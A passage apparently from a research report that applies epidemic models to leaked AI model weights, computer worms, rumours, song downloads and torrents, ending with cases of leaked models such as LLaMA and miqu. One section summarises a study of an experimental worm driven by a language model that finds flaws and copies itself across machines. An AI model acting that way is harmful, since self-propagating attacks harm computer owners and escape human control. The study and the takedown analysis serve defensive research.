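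The jump remained when Scarselli and colleagues allowed ten times as many tests. It also appeared in networks where a few people have far more contacts than everyone else, which probably describe file sharing better than a grid does. Other models with different limits behave similarly. *Disease-induced resource constraints can trigger explosive epidemics* found a jump when the cost of healing people strains a limited supply of resources. In *Bi-stability of SUDR+K model of epidemics and test kits applied to COVID-19*, changing the daily number of new test kits by a few per cent can make the difference between a full epidemic and one that practically disappears.

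The number of existing cases can matter as much as R0. Scarselli and colleagues also simulated an outbreak with an R0 of 2. Testing would have stopped it if it had started small, but with 10,000 people already infected, there were too many suspected cases to test. A 30-day lockdown restored control only if it reduced R0 by more than about 0.5. After a weaker lockdown, there were still slightly too many suspected cases to test, and the disease went on to infect a large part of the population.

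A lockdown lowers r, which raises the tipping point and, if r becomes negative, makes cases fall without any testing. A takedown team that can remove 200 copies a day but faces 1,000 copies could recover without hiring anyone if the doubling time rose from one day to more than three and a half. A hosting site might slow the spread this much by temporarily holding all new uploads of very large files for review, though that would also delay many lawful uploads.

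The evidence from real epidemics is thinner. Scarselli and colleagues found that during Italy's second wave of Covid-19, cases grew faster than exponentially for a period while the share of tests that were positive rose, as their model predicts. However, they chose Italy because its second wave was especially clear, and colder weather or more contact between people could also have sped up the growth. Reported case counts are also least reliable when tests are scarce.

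### Work per case, and what automation changes

C is the number of copies removed per day, but the team may spend most of its effort on leads that turn up nothing. Contreras and colleagues estimate that the share of traced contacts who test positive is roughly the reproduction number divided by the number of contacts per case. If each case infects two people and has 20 contacts, one contact in ten is infected, so finding 300 infected contacts a day means reaching 3,000 people. The 300 came to less than one per day for each of Germany's 400 health departments, but the researchers still judged this a considerable effort because staff also had to identify, call and advise all the other people.

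Other ways of searching can be even less efficient. At the time, fewer than 4% of people in Germany with flu-like symptoms had Covid-19, so testing all of them would have taken more than 25 tests per case found. Testing people at random finds even fewer cases per test when the disease is rare. If the same is true of leaked files, the last few copies will take the most work to find, unless something links them to copies the team already knows about.

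False leads reduce the number of copies a team can take down. Suppose ten people work eight hours a day and need six minutes to check a lead. They can check 800 leads a day, and if one in four is a real copy, they remove 200. If only one in 40 is real, because most leads are lawful models with similar names or files of a similar size, they remove 20. With daily doubling, the tipping point then falls from 289 copies to 29.

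Tracing downloaders would take more work than that. In the earlier takedown example, tracers would have to investigate 500 downloaders for each one who goes on to upload the file. Widening the search adds to the work, even if it catches more cases. *Using a household-structured branching process to analyse contact tracing* found that tracing whole households slowed epidemics more than tracing individuals did, but health workers had to trace and isolate more people.

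Software could help in several ways, with very different results. If it cuts the time to check a lead from six minutes to 36 seconds, the team can remove 2,000 copies a day instead of 200. This is the same tenfold increase as before, and it allows 3.3 more days of delay if the number of copies doubles daily.

Software that finds and deletes copies without human involvement does more, because its work can grow with the number of copies. If it removes each copy at a rate of a per day, and people deal with the rest, the tipping point becomes C/(r − a). If copies double daily (r ≈ 0.693), people remove 200 a day (C = 200) and a = 0.5, the tipping point is about 1,035 copies. If a exceeds 0.693, there is no tipping point, and removal outpaces growth however many copies there are. But if a person has to approve every deletion, the number of deletions people can approve each day limits removal again.

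This also assumes that the software can recognise every copy. If it detects only exact matches, then for altered versions of the file a is zero and the tipping point remains at its original, lower value. The software is also useless on sites that do not run it. Scarabel and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about phone apps that trace contacts automatically. The apps are fast, but too few people used them to reach the coverage needed to control Covid-19.

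Automation can also shorten the time before anyone notices a copy, which may be its greatest benefit. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used an EU database to estimate how long illegal posts stayed up on five platforms in 2024. The averages ranged from 6 days on TikTok to 286 on YouTube. They then simulated posts spreading through a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removal within nine hours on average cut the number of people reached by at least 95%, and removal within a day cut it by about 60%. When the average delay exceeded 46 days, removal had no noticeable effect on how common illegal posts were.

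Most platforms nevertheless report that they usually act within 24 hours of being told about a post. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or reports it. The comparison is loose because the platforms report medians, and a few very slow removals can greatly raise an average. But if leaks are similar, processing takedown notices faster would typically save at most about a day. With daily doubling, saving a day would halve the capacity needed. Noticing the first copy after one day instead of seven would reduce it from 89 removals a day to between one and two.

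## How well did epidemic models describe computer worms?

A scanning worm fits the assumptions of the SIR equations more closely than anything else that spreads between computers. It picks internet addresses at random, tries the same security flaw at each one, and copies itself onto any computer that has the flaw. This is essentially the random mixing that the equations assume. The worm spreads without anyone choosing to pass it on, so its transmission rate does not depend on people's interest in it. The susceptible group is a definite set of machines, and researchers can at least estimate its size.

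For such a worm, the transmission rate follows from the design of the program. The older kind of internet address has 32 bits, so there are 2³² of them, or about 4.3 billion. If N computers are vulnerable and each infected one probes r addresses per second, then early in the outbreak it infects

β = rN/2³²

others per second. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, used this formula with 360,000 vulnerable computers and ten probes per second. They based both values on Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. With these values, an infected computer takes 20 minutes on average to find a new victim, and the number of infected computers doubles every 14 minutes. Epidemiologists cannot calculate β for a disease in this way and have to estimate it from cases.

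### Viruses on floppy disks

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM began publishing epidemic models of computer viruses in 1991, when viruses spread mainly through people exchanging disks and programs. White, Kephart and Chess describe the basic version in *Computer Viruses* (1995). Each day, there is some chance that an infected computer passes the virus on (the birth rate) and some chance that its user finds and removes it (the death rate). A cleaned computer can catch the virus again, as in the SIS model. They simulated 100 computers. When the birth rate was five times the death rate, the virus spread and then levelled off. The SIS equations predict a plateau of about 80 infected computers in this case. When the birth rate was 10% below the death rate, the virus reached a few computers and died out.

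IBM also recorded virus incidents for six years among several hundred thousand business computers. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses appeared in these incidents, and the successful ones took months or years to become common. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the small share partly to viruses being below the epidemic threshold, and the slow growth to local exchange. If people swap disks with the same few colleagues, a virus often reaches computers that already have it, and White and colleagues found that growth can then be roughly linear instead of exponential. The epidemic threshold therefore seemed to apply to computer viruses as it does to diseases, but the assumption of random mixing did not.

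Incident counts could also rise without viruses spreading any faster. In early 1992, news reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe millions of hard disks on 6 March. People rushed to buy anti-virus software, and reported incidents rose to record levels in the two weeks before that date. The increase came from users finding infections that had gone unnoticed for days or weeks, not from faster spread. They found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reports of a leaked model could likewise jump after a news story if it prompted people to look for existing copies.

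### Code Red and the logistic curve

The first two versions of the Code Red worm were an accidental test of random mixing. In the first, released on 13 July 2001, a programming error made every copy try the same lists of addresses. It spread linearly and infected few machines. The second version, released on 19 July, exploited the same security flaw but chose addresses at random. It infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours.

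Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a model to the second version. They assumed that infected machines stay infected, so there is no removed group. Writing a for the infected fraction of vulnerable machines and K for the number of others that each one infects per hour at the start, the model is

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

and its solution is the logistic curve, a = exp(K(t − T))/(1 + exp(K(t − T))), where T is the time at which half of the machines are infected. The curve rises exponentially at first and then flattens out as the worm runs short of new targets.

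Nobody could count every infected machine on the internet, but the worm probed all addresses equally often, so the number of probes that reached any one site was proportional to the number of infected machines worldwide. Staniford and colleagues used hourly counts from a single organisation and got a good fit with a K of 1.8 per hour, which means doubling every 23 minutes. The worm's author had programmed it to stop at midnight and start again on 1 August, when the best fit was a K of about 0.7. The code had not changed, so K could only have fallen because there were fewer vulnerable machines. The ratio of the two values put their number at a little under 40% of the July figure, which gave an estimate of how much patching had happened in eleven days.

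Published figures for Code Red's growth rate in July disagree. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of 37 minutes. The logistic fit gives 23 minutes, and the settings in *Internet Quarantine* give 14. After five unnoticed hours, one infected computer would have become about 280 with a 37-minute doubling time and about 8,000 with a 23-minute one. The data on Code Red are unusually good, so estimates for a leaked file would probably be at least as uncertain.

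The logistic model stopped fitting the data in the last four hours of 19 July, when the number of probes fell. A logistic curve can level off but cannot fall. Staniford and colleagues, who had data for only part of that period, concluded that the worm had infected nearly every server it could.

### Adding patching and congestion

Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, explained the fall with two changes to the model. Owners and internet providers were cleaning, patching and disconnecting machines while the worm spread, and the flood of probes was overloading some routers, which slowed the worm down. With P for the fraction of machines that owners patch before the worm reaches them, their two-factor model is:

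dS/dt = −β(I)SI − μS(I + R)

dI/dt = β(I)SI − γI

dR/dt = γI

dP/dt = μS(I + R)

β(I) = β₀(1 − I)^η

The patching term grows with I + R, the fraction of machines ever infected, because people hear about a worm as it spreads and then protect their machines. In the last equation, a larger η means congestion slows the worm more. Zou and colleagues set η to 3, so when 30% of machines are infectious, the transmission rate falls to about a third of its initial value.

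Their other values were 0.8 for β₀, 0.05 for γ and 0.06 for μ, per unit of model time. These give an R0 of 16, and the plain SIR model predicts that practically every server would be infected at that value. In the two-factor model, the number of infectious machines peaks and then declines, as the number of probes did. By the time the logistic model showed the worm near saturation, the two-factor model showed it on roughly 60% of vulnerable servers.

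There is independent evidence that infected machines were removed. Of about 350,000 machines that had been sending probes, more than 150,000 had stopped before midnight. The evidence that congestion slowed the worm is weaker because it is mainly reports of router failures. The 60% figure was calculated from the fitted model rather than counted. Zou and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match the Code Red data and said that predicting a future worm would require a way to determine them beforehand.

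The logistic and two-factor curves look very similar in the first hours, when a forecast would be most useful. Zou and colleagues warned that extrapolating from a traditional epidemic model will overestimate how far a worm spreads, because the model leaves out people's response to the worm. Neither model could have predicted that the worm would stop at midnight, which analysts could learn only by reading its code.

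They also objected to using the SIS model for worms, because someone who cleans a computer usually repairs the flaw too. Code Red was a partial exception. Restarting an infected server removed the worm but left the flaw, so the server could be infected again.

### Slammer and the limit on human response

Slammer, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software in January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red. A machine infected with Code Red had to wait for replies from the addresses it probed. Slammer fit in a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so each infected machine sent it out as fast as its connection allowed, averaging about 4,000 probes per second early on.

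Researchers counted about 75,000 infected machines, a number they considered a minimum. The formula for β gives a doubling time of about ten seconds for that number of machines. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported 8.5 seconds, which would correspond to about 88,000 vulnerable machines. The simple model therefore came close to the actual growth rate using only the worm's probing speed and a rough count of infected machines.

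If the number of infected machines doubles every 8.5 seconds, it grows from one to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. The logistic model fitted the worm's spread extremely well for about that long. After roughly three minutes, the worm reached its full rate of 55 million probes per second. Growth then slowed abruptly because parts of the network had no bandwidth left, but the worm still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

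A patch was available before the flaw that Slammer exploited became public. Within an hour of the outbreak's start, many sites were blocking the type of traffic the worm used, with little disruption because little else of importance used it. According to Moore and colleagues, this reduced congestion but did not limit the spread, since even the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected nearly every susceptible machine. A larger response team would not have helped, because the worm had finished spreading before anyone could identify it.

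### How fast and how widely defences must act

*Internet Quarantine* simulated two ways of blocking a worm to find how fast an automatic defence would have to be. With address blocking, computers ignore all traffic from a list of known infected machines, and each newly infected machine has to be added. With content filtering, they reject any traffic that matches the worm's signature, a pattern in its data, so identifying the worm once is enough to block every copy.

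In the best case, every computer on the internet took part in the defence and received each warning after the same reaction time, which included detection. Moore and colleagues counted a defence as fully effective if, in 95% of simulated outbreaks, the worm had infected no more than 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. They avoided averages because early luck affects how far a worm spreads. In 100 simulations without any defence, the worm had infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours, but 80% at the 95th percentile.

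Against Code Red, address blocking had to take effect within 20 minutes, while content filtering could take up to two hours. Address blocking stops machines one at a time, and an infected machine takes 20 minutes on average to find a new victim. Content filtering stops all infected machines at once, so its deadline depends on how many are infected by then. At the simulated rate, one infected machine becomes about 420 in two hours, or just over 0.1% of those at risk, which leaves some margin in case the worm happens to spread faster than average.

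Removing public copies of leaked weights one at a time resembles address blocking, and refusing every upload that matches the file resembles content filtering. Against the worm, content filtering gave defenders six times as long to react.

Faster worms leave less time under either method:

| Probes per second | Goal | Address blocking | Content filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Code Red) | at most 1% infected | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
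| 100 | at most 10% infected | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |

Against a worm sending 1,000 probes per second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes. Slammer sent probes faster than that but had fewer possible victims, so it grew about as fast as a Code Red-like worm sending 830 probes per second. A worldwide filter would therefore have had to recognise and block Slammer within about two minutes.

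These limits assume that everyone takes part. For a more realistic test, Moore and colleagues used a map of 11,582 networks that make up the internet and placed the vulnerable machines where Code Red had infected machines. They kept the reaction time at two hours and used content filtering. When the organisations in 75% of networks, chosen at random, filtered their own traffic, Code Red still infected over a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. When the 20 best-connected internet providers filtered all traffic through their networks, it infected a minority of vulnerable machines, and with 40 providers it infected less than 5%.

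The providers did better because they carry so much of other people's traffic. The ten largest could block almost 90% of the routes between vulnerable machines, while 75% of customer networks could block only about 75% of them. Takedown could benefit in the same way if enough of the copying goes through a few large hosts.

The faster a worm spreads, the larger the share of routes a defence must cover. Moore and colleagues tested filters at the 100 largest providers, which covered about 99% of routes. Against a worm that made 100 probes per second, the filters could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. Without filters, each machine infected with this worm finds nearly 30 victims an hour. If 1% of its probes still get through, it finds one about every three hours, and the number of infected machines doubles roughly every two hours. At Code Red's speed, with 1% of probes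 getting through, the number takes almost a day to double, which leaves time for people to repair machines.

### Machines that stay infected

The Conficker worm shows how low the recovery rate can be even when a fix exists. Microsoft had just released a patch when researchers first detected the worm in November 2008, but by January 2009 a third of machines were still unpatched. An industry group then took control of the internet domains that infected machines contacted for instructions. This largely cut off the worm's operators and produced a log of the machines still infected.

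Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed these logs for 62 countries. The median rate of decline was 0.009 per week, or 37% per year, so the number of infected machines halved about every year and a half. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the patch. Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on the rate. Cleanup was slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP, so some of the decline may have occurred only because people bought new machines.

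The attackers had abandoned Conficker early on, so the decline mostly reflects cleanup rather than a contest between attackers and defenders. But because the worm had been abandoned, some internet providers may not have thought it worth contacting customers about, and a more harmful worm might have disappeared faster. Counting machines from the logs was also difficult, because one computer can appear under many addresses over time. Earlier research had found that this can inflate counts tenfold within days.

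Some infections persist because the program continues to spread. Mozi infected routers, video recorders and similar devices, and in late 2023 someone used its own network to distribute an update meant to shut it down. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports that nearly two years later there were still about 12,500 infected devices a day on average, compared with earlier estimates of 10,000 to 20,000 for 2019 and about 17,000 for 2022. Devices were still infecting others through old flaws that nobody had repaired. The SIS model, with its steady level of infection, probably describes Mozi better than SIR does.

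### Worms that are not tied to one flaw

Code Red, Slammer and Conficker each had a fixed set of ways to spread, so a computer without the weaknesses a worm exploited was safe from it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm that uses an open-weight language model to look for weaknesses in each new target and work out an attack. The worm takes control of the computer itself, unlike a self-copying prompt, and runs the model on machines it has already taken over.

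The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that they had given common real-world weaknesses. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network, through chains of about five generations. It also read published security advisories while running and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

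In an epidemic model, patching one flaw may only slightly slow a worm that can exploit several. Suppose that a worm can use any of five flaws, and that each flaw is present on 20% of computers independently of the others. About 67% of computers then have at least one. If every owner repairs the same flaw, 59% are still vulnerable, and the reproduction number falls by only 12%. The same repair would leave no vulnerable computers for a worm that relied on that flaw alone. Newly published flaws can also make computers susceptible again.

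Content filtering may lose its advantage too. Moore and colleagues noted that a worm whose data changed with every infection could require a separate signature for each infected machine, and filtering would then work no better than address blocking. For a worm as fast as Code Red, that would cut the time defenders have to react from two hours to 20 minutes. An AI-driven worm that devises a different attack for each target might have a similar effect, although defenders could still look for features its copies have in common.

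The experimental worm spread much more slowly than its predecessors. It took a week to go from one machine to about 21, which is between four and five doublings. Slammer doubled that many times in less than a minute. The comparison is limited because the experimental network was small, so the worm could have run out of reachable targets before the week was over. But at anything like that speed, people would have time to isolate infected machines, provided they noticed them.

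## Do things that people choose to share spread like infections?

Unlike a computer worm, a rumour, song or leaked file spreads only if one person decides to pass it on and another decides to take it. Those decisions can depend on publicity or on how many people already know, and the SIR equations have no term for either.

### Rumours

In 1964, Goffman and Newill pointed out an analogy between the spread of disease and the spread of information. Daley and Kendall replied in *Epidemics and Rumours* (1964) that models of rumours can behave quite differently from models of epidemics, depending on why people stop spreading the rumour. Their model divides people into ignorants, who have not heard the rumour; spreaders, who pass it on; and stiflers, who know it but no longer tell anyone. A spreader becomes a stifler after meeting people who already know the rumour.

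Write S, I and R for the three fractions, β for the rate at which spreaders tell people and σ for the rate at which meeting informed people makes them stop. The equations, as Ducasse (2026), in *Propagation of opinions on a network*, sets them out in different letters, are:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − σI(I + R)

dR/dt = σI(I + R)

Here σ(I + R) replaces the constant recovery rate γ. It is close to zero at the start because hardly anyone knows the rumour yet, so early growth is dI/dt ≈ βI and the rumour spreads however small β is.

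Since I + R = 1 − S, the second equation becomes dI/dt = (β + σ)SI − σI. *A deterministic mathematical model for the spread of two rumors* (2017) notes that this is the SIR equation with β + σ in place of β. The final size is then the same as in an SIR epidemic with an R0 of 1 + β/σ, which is always above one.

In the basic version β equals σ, so the equivalent R0 is 2 and about 80% of people hear the rumour. Lebensztayn and Rodriguez (2025) proved in *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models* that the share of people spreading it peaks at 30.7% in a large population. If only one in ten meetings with an informed person makes a spreader stop, their formula gives a peak of 76%. Even if σ is ten times β, about 18% of people hear the rumour.

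Moderation brings the threshold back: if moderators silence spreaders at a rate of δ per day, a new rumour fails to take off only when δ exceeds β. In the earlier worked example, where β is 0.5, they would need a rate above 0.5 per day instead of 0.3, because spreaders of something new do not stop by themselves. Takedown could also weaken the stopping effect, because someone who has little reason to upload a file while it is easy to find may change their mind once the other copies are gone.

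Where a rumour spreads depends on whom people look at when they decide that it is old news. Ducasse simulated communities arranged in a ring. When people considered only their own community, the rumour spread as a wave and reached every community about equally. When they also considered communities further away, it ended up in separate bubbles.

### Publicity and imitation

Many people adopt something without hearing of it from an earlier adopter. Frank Bass allowed for this in a model that he published in 1969 to describe sales of consumer durables. With A for the fraction of potential adopters who have adopted, it is

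dA/dt = (p + qA)(1 − A)

Here p is the rate at which people adopt because of an outside source, such as advertising or news, and q measures imitation of earlier adopters. If p is zero, the model gives the logistic curve that fitted Code Red. If q is zero, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows as fewer people are left to adopt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.01 and q is 0.3 per day. Half of the potential adopters then have the product after 11 days, which is also when adoption is fastest. The outside source accounts for only 11% of all adoptions, a share given by (p/q) × ln(1 + q/p), and imitation accounts for the rest. Tracing that prevented all imitation from the first day would slow the spread but not stop it, because the source would still reach 1% of the remaining people each day, and half would have the product after 69 days. The outbreak has no threshold below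 which it dies out, so the only way to end it is to deal with the source.

### When one exposure is not enough

In the SIR model, a single contact can be enough to infect someone. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, studied behaviour that people take up only after several others have, which they called complex contagion. Their examples include risky social movements, avant-garde fashions and unproven technologies.

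Suppose that everyone has ten contacts chosen at random and adopts a behaviour once two of those contacts have. A single adopter persuades almost nobody, so R0 is practically zero. If 0.1% of the population has adopted the behaviour, about one person in 22,000 has at least two adopters among their contacts. At 10%, about one in four does. Whether the behaviour spreads depends on how many people start it and whether they know the same people.

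Centola and Macy found that ties between distant parts of a network, which help information travel, can slow the spread of complex contagions. One such tie provides only one exposure, but a complex contagion needs a wide bridge, meaning several ties between the same two groups. Wide bridges are common among neighbours, but *Complex contagions*, a later chapter (2022), describes them also forming between distant users of sites like Facebook.

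The result depends on how strictly people keep to their thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) concluded instead that long ties speed up contagion when people sometimes adopt after fewer exposures than they usually need, because an occasional early adopter can start the spread in a new place.

Takedown would work better against a complex contagion than a simple one. In the example with ten contacts, suppose 10% of people have adopted and moderators hide half of those adopters. The share of people who see at least two adopters falls from 26% to 9%, while the share who see at least one falls only from 65% to 40%. People probably need little encouragement to download a free file, though those who fear malware might wait until others have tried it.

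### Broadcasts and chains on Twitter

In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2015), Goel, Anderson and colleagues measured how much online sharing happens in chains. They collected links to videos, images, news stories and petitions posted on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. They counted a post as a repost if an account the user followed had posted the same link earlier, and as a new introduction otherwise. This gave them about a billion cascades, each with one introduction and all the reposts that followed from it.

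The average cascade contained 1.3 posts, so each post led to about 0.23 others. About 99% of posts either introduced a link or came from immediate followers of the person who had introduced it. Only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts. Goldstein, Watts and Goel (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, had found similar patterns in seven online settings, including communications platforms and networked games.

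Large cascades could still have spread through chains of reposts, so Goel and colleagues calculated the average number of steps between any two posts in a cascade. This average is about 2 if everyone reposts from one source, and it rises as chains get longer. For images and videos, the median was below 3 even in cascades of 10,000 reposts or more. For petitions it was between 7 and 8, which corresponds to a tree three or four generations deep. The researchers suspect this is because fewer accounts with huge audiences broadcast petitions. A leaked file may spread more like a petition than like a celebrity's photograph if such accounts avoid linking to it.

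They also simulated SIR spread among 25 million users. The model failed to match the observed cascades when users had similar numbers of followers. It came much closer when a few users had up to a million followers and each post led to an average of about 0.5 others. With those settings, it reproduced how often links became popular and the weak relationship between a cascade's size and the length of its chains, but not the full variety of cascades. Very large cascades can therefore occur even when the average is well below one, because a link occasionally reaches someone with a vast audience.

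The data leave out copying by email or on other sites, so some posts counted as introductions may belong to chains. Three-quarters of reposts named their source. For the rest, the researchers inferred that the source was the followed account that had posted most recently. When they tested this rule on official retweets, it was right 79% of the time.

### Song downloads

Researchers who have only daily totals have to infer how something spreads from the shape of a curve. *Modelling song popularity as a contagious process* (Rosati, Woolhouse and colleagues, 2021) did this for music downloads to Nokia phones in Great Britain from 2007 to 2014. The study took the 1,000 most downloaded songs, left out 50 Christmas and holiday songs, and fitted the SIR model to the other 950. The model fitted 828 acceptably.

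Rosati and colleagues also fitted a spline, a flexible curve that assumes nothing about how songs spread. It was closer to the data than the SIR model for 484 of the 950 songs, or 51%. They argue that this does not count against contagion, because the spline also fitted better in 47% of the epidemics they had simulated with the SIR model. They did not run the same test on simulated downloads driven by radio play or advertising. Without that test, the result shows only that the download curves are compatible with contagion.

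The fitted values make it look unlikely that contagion alone drove the downloads. The median R0 was 2.8 for dance music, 35 for pop and 3,430 for electronica, and seven songs had values above a million. A typical electronica song in the sample had about 4,700 downloads, so an R0 of 3,430 would mean that one fan could directly persuade nearly three-quarters of everyone who downloaded it. Rosati and colleagues suggest that electronica fans may be closely connected. It seems more likely that fans heard about a release from the same source and downloaded it within days, a pattern the SIR model can fit only with an enormous R0. The researchers also suggest that a model with an initial pulse might better represent marketing.

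Social influence does affect how popular songs become, however. Rosati and colleagues describe an experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts played the same new songs to several separate groups. When listeners could see other people's opinions, the gap between hits and failures widened and it became harder to predict which songs would succeed.

### Torrents

Torrents look like good candidates for an epidemic model, since their users download from one another. Guo, Chen and colleagues, in *Measurements, Analysis, and Modeling of BitTorrent-like Systems*, examined 48 days of records from late 2003, which covered more than 1,500 torrents. In an epidemic, new cases start slowly and speed up. In these torrents, the rate at which new downloaders arrived was highest at the beginning and then fell exponentially:

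λ(t) = λ₀ × exp(−t/m)

Here λ₀ is the number of arrivals per day at the start, and m is the average time between the torrent's release and a downloader's arrival. Two further sets of records from 2004 showed the same decline over several months.

People copy a torrent's file from one another in chains, but they find the torrent through a website, and how many arrive depends on how long ago it appeared there. When more people share the file, downloads get faster, but demand for it doesn't increase.

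The torrent dies when the last person with a complete copy leaves before the next downloader has finished. If people with complete copies leave at a rate of γ per day, Guo and colleagues' estimate of the torrent's life is

m × ln(λ₀/γ)

This gave an average of 8.3 days, compared with 8.9 in the records. People kept sharing for an average of only 8.4 hours after they finished downloading, which makes γ about 2.9 per day. With 100 arrivals on the first day and an m of three days, a torrent would attract about 300 people and last 11 days. With 1,000 arrivals on the first day, it would last only a week longer.

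Many torrents therefore disappear without any takedown, but too late to limit the spread. In this example, half of the downloaders arrive within about two days, and removing the website's listing after three days would prevent at most 37% of downloads. The formula also assumes that the original uploader leaves once someone else has the whole file. A single holder who continues sharing can keep the torrent alive indefinitely, and Guo and colleagues found torrents in which someone stayed until the last downloader finished.

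### Why an S-shaped curve does not prove contagion

Goel and colleagues note that marketing and mass media can produce an S-shaped curve of total adoptions, which researchers have often treated as a sign of contagion. In their Twitter data, the cascade closest to a pure broadcast and the one with the longest chains had almost indistinguishable curves.

The calculations in the table show how this can happen. The first row is the earlier Bass example, in which imitation accounts for 89% of adoptions. In the second row, nobody influences anybody else, but publicity grows steadily, so the rate at which the remaining people adopt rises by 0.01 per day each day.

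| | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly imitation | 11% | 41% | 77% | 94% |
| Publicity only | 12% | 39% | 68% | 86% |

The two cases would be hard to tell apart from real download counts over the first ten days. But if a response team silenced every existing adopter from day 5, adoption on day 10 would be 15% instead of 41% in the first case, and would still be 39% in the second.

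Knowing who is friends with whom isn't enough to tell whether a behavior spread between them, because friends often resemble each other before either influences the other. Sociologists call this homophily. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, give the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, or they may have become friends because both like thrills. Or both may have jumped because the bridge was collapsing. Restraining Joey would help to protect Ian only if Joey inspired him.

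Shalizi and Thomas proved that when an unmeasured trait affects both friendship and behaviour, observation alone cannot separate influence from homophily (the tendency of similar people to become friends) without strong assumptions. They also showed that a popular argument for influence can mislead. According to this argument, if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, and Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's better than the reverse, then Joey probably influenced Ian. In 5,000 simulations of 400 people whose behaviour depended on a hidden trait and who never influenced one another, the difference in prediction still pointed towards influence about 77% of the time.

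*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that friends also share surroundings, which can change their behaviour at the same time. Two forum members who download leaked weights on the same evening may have talked to each other, or they may have read the same news story, or each may have owned hardware that could run the model and searched for it independently.

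### Which data could tell them apart?

The most useful record would show who copied from whom, and when. For a file, it would include the time of each download, the link the downloader followed and the copy each new upload came from. For a jailbreak, it would include the time of each post and the earlier post its author had seen. With such records, researchers could build trees like those of Goel and colleagues and directly count how many new cases each case led to.

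Even without a full record of who got a copy from whom, timing can help distinguish person-to-person sharing from spread driven by publicity. If people pass something on, new copies should become more frequent as the number of existing copies grows. If publicity drives the spread, new copies should follow news stories and searches, even on sites that had no copies before.

But even a complete record of copying would not show what would have happened without a given copy. Someone who downloaded the file from one address might have found it at another an hour later, in which case removing the first copy would have achieved little. A takedown team with a backlog could test this by choosing at random which forums to clear first, then comparing how many new copies members of those forums upload with how many members of the forums still waiting do. If early removal made no difference, the uploaders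 were probably getting the file, or the idea of sharing it, from somewhere else.

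## How have leaked and withdrawn model weights spread?

Between 2022 and 2024, developers lost control of at least four AI models for which there are enough public records to reconstruct how copies appeared. Hackers stole one, people with authorised access apparently leaked two, and Microsoft published the fourth, then withdrew it. The records contain dates, addresses and a few download counts, but very little about who copied the file from whom.

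### Four models that got out

NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories, began offering anime-style pictures on 3 October 2022. Three days later, hackers attacked the company's server and released the picture model and its training code as a torrent. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, report that the files spread quickly across Chinese social media, along with tutorials. By 19 October links to the model were failing, and novelai.dev, a Chinese user guide, asked anyone who could to share backups. Six weeks later, NovelAI's developer, Anlatan (2022), sent a copyright notice to the code-hosting site GitHub. The notice listed a repository that linked to the leaked files, along with 23 copies of that repository under other accounts. It was the second time the company had found the repository's owner distributing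 its model and code.

The number of NovelAI downloads is unknown, but Zhang and colleagues found indirect evidence of use. They examined 197,068 orders on a Chinese site where customers commission drawings, comparing anime character portraits, which the leaked model could imitate, with wallpapers, which it was unlikely to do well. After the leak, portrait prices fell 47% and portrait orders rose 235% relative to wallpapers. The paper reports these changes as 64% and 121% because Zhang and colleagues read differences in logarithms as percentages. Changes this large suggest that people were making real use of the model within months. The number of copies can't be inferred from them, since a few artists with one copy each could fill many orders.

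In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a set of four language models, to researchers who applied for access. A torrent appeared on the message board 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The leaker accidentally included the personal download link that Meta had sent them. Shawn Presser, who posts as shawwn, found the link and publicised it because it was much faster than the torrent. Meta disabled the link within two hours. About 90 minutes later, Presser had put a full copy on a storage service that charges nothing for downloads. The announcement got more than 140,000 views. Presser had no count of downloads but assumed that thousands of people downloaded the files.

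Presser also thought Meta could identify the leaker by matching the link against its list of approved researchers. This would have been backward tracing with an almost perfect record, but it would not have affected the people who already had the files.

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model named miqu to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models (Gao, 2024, *Where does Miqu come from?*). The Decoder reported that an anonymous user posted the link on 4chan the same day. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the AI company Mistral, then publicly confirmed that miqu was an old Mistral model. In a statement that VentureBeat printed, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access for the leak and said the leaked version carried a watermark. Hugging Face users disagreed about what to do. In a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one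 wrote that Mistral did not seem to care and that nobody should take the file down without asking the company first.

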